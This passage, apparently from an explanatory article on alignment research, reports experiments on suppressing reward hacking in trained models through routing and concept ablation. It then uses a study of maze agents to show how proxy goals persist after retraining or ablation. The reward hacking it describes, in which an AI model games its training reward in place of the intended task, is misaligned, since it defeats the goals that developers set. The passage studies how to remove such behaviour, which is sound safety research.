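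The same experiments included a method related to concept ablation, which adds a vector for reward hacking to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already pushes the model towards hacking, training should teach it less of that behaviour. This reduced hacking but did not eliminate it, and the model did worse at the game than with routing.

Routing can also weaken performance on the intended task. A model sometimes hacks so much in training that it never practises the task, and skills it needs can end up in the neurons that the researchers delete. In two of six toy environments, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero when Ward and colleagues left out the extra training that is part of the method's final form. They don't report what happens if training continues after the deletion. The reward would still favour hacking, so the remaining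 network could learn to hack as the original model did.

### Goals that outlast their rewards

If someone removed the CoinRun agent's tendency to go right and then resumed training on the original levels, every success would reinforce that tendency again. Further training would be safer if it rewarded only the intended goal, but even then earlier goals can persist.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze. Most of the agents then trained on a second object, with no reward for the first. To measure the agents' preferences, the researchers put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first. They trained 298 agents and tested each on 276 pairs.

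The preferences were fairly consistent. A single score for each object, based on three-quarters of the pairs, predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. After the second stage, agents still valued the colour and shape of their first target, although neither had to be present in that stage. If both targets shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for it, and the agent learned less about the new feature.

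To explain this, Brown and Young treat an object's value as the sum of its features' values. Training raises the current target's value until it reaches a fixed level. In the simplest version, where no feature is more noticeable than another, the target's features share this increase equally.

Suppose training raises the value of a rewarded object to a fixed level of 4. An agent trained on red diamonds then values red at 2 and diamonds at 2. If it next trains on red crosses, they start with a value of 2 because they are red. Red and cross each gain 1, so the agent values red at 3, diamonds at 2 and crosses at 1. It now values a red diamond at 5 and a red cross at 4, even though its latest training rewarded only red crosses.

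The full model, which lets features differ and influence each other, correctly predicted which object an agent would prefer in 88% of cases. A version that used only the last stage was correct in 77%. But a version that left out the order of the stages was correct in 87%, so we can't yet conclude much about order from the model. Each agent came from a single training run, and all were small networks in simple mazes.

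Brown and Young's model allows a rough prediction of what would happen if a goal were removed, though they did not remove any themselves. Suppose diamonds are the intended goal, red is the proxy, and every training maze contains a red diamond. The agent initially values diamonds and red at 2 each.

| Procedure | Red | Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate red and stop | 0 | 2 |
| Ablate red and train with the ablation on | 0 | 4 |
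| The same, then switch the ablation off | 2 | 4 |
| Set the weight for red to zero and train freely | 1 | 3 |
| Set the weight for red to zero, train with red ablated, then train freely | 0 | 4 |

Free training after the edit restores half of the proxy, because the deletion leaves a shortfall that red and diamond then share. Training under ablation makes diamond, the intended goal, fill the whole shortfall. But training doesn't correct the old weight for red while red is ablated, so the proxy returns when the ablation is switched off. Only the last procedure removes the proxy permanently, because diamond already fills the shortfall by the time the network could learn red again.

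This depends heavily on whether training stops once the target is valuable enough. If training kept pushing the value up, red would start to grow again alongside diamond. It also depends on someone being able to find and delete the weight for red, and on the agent having no other way to detect red, which was not true of cheese in the maze or buzzsaws in CoinRun.
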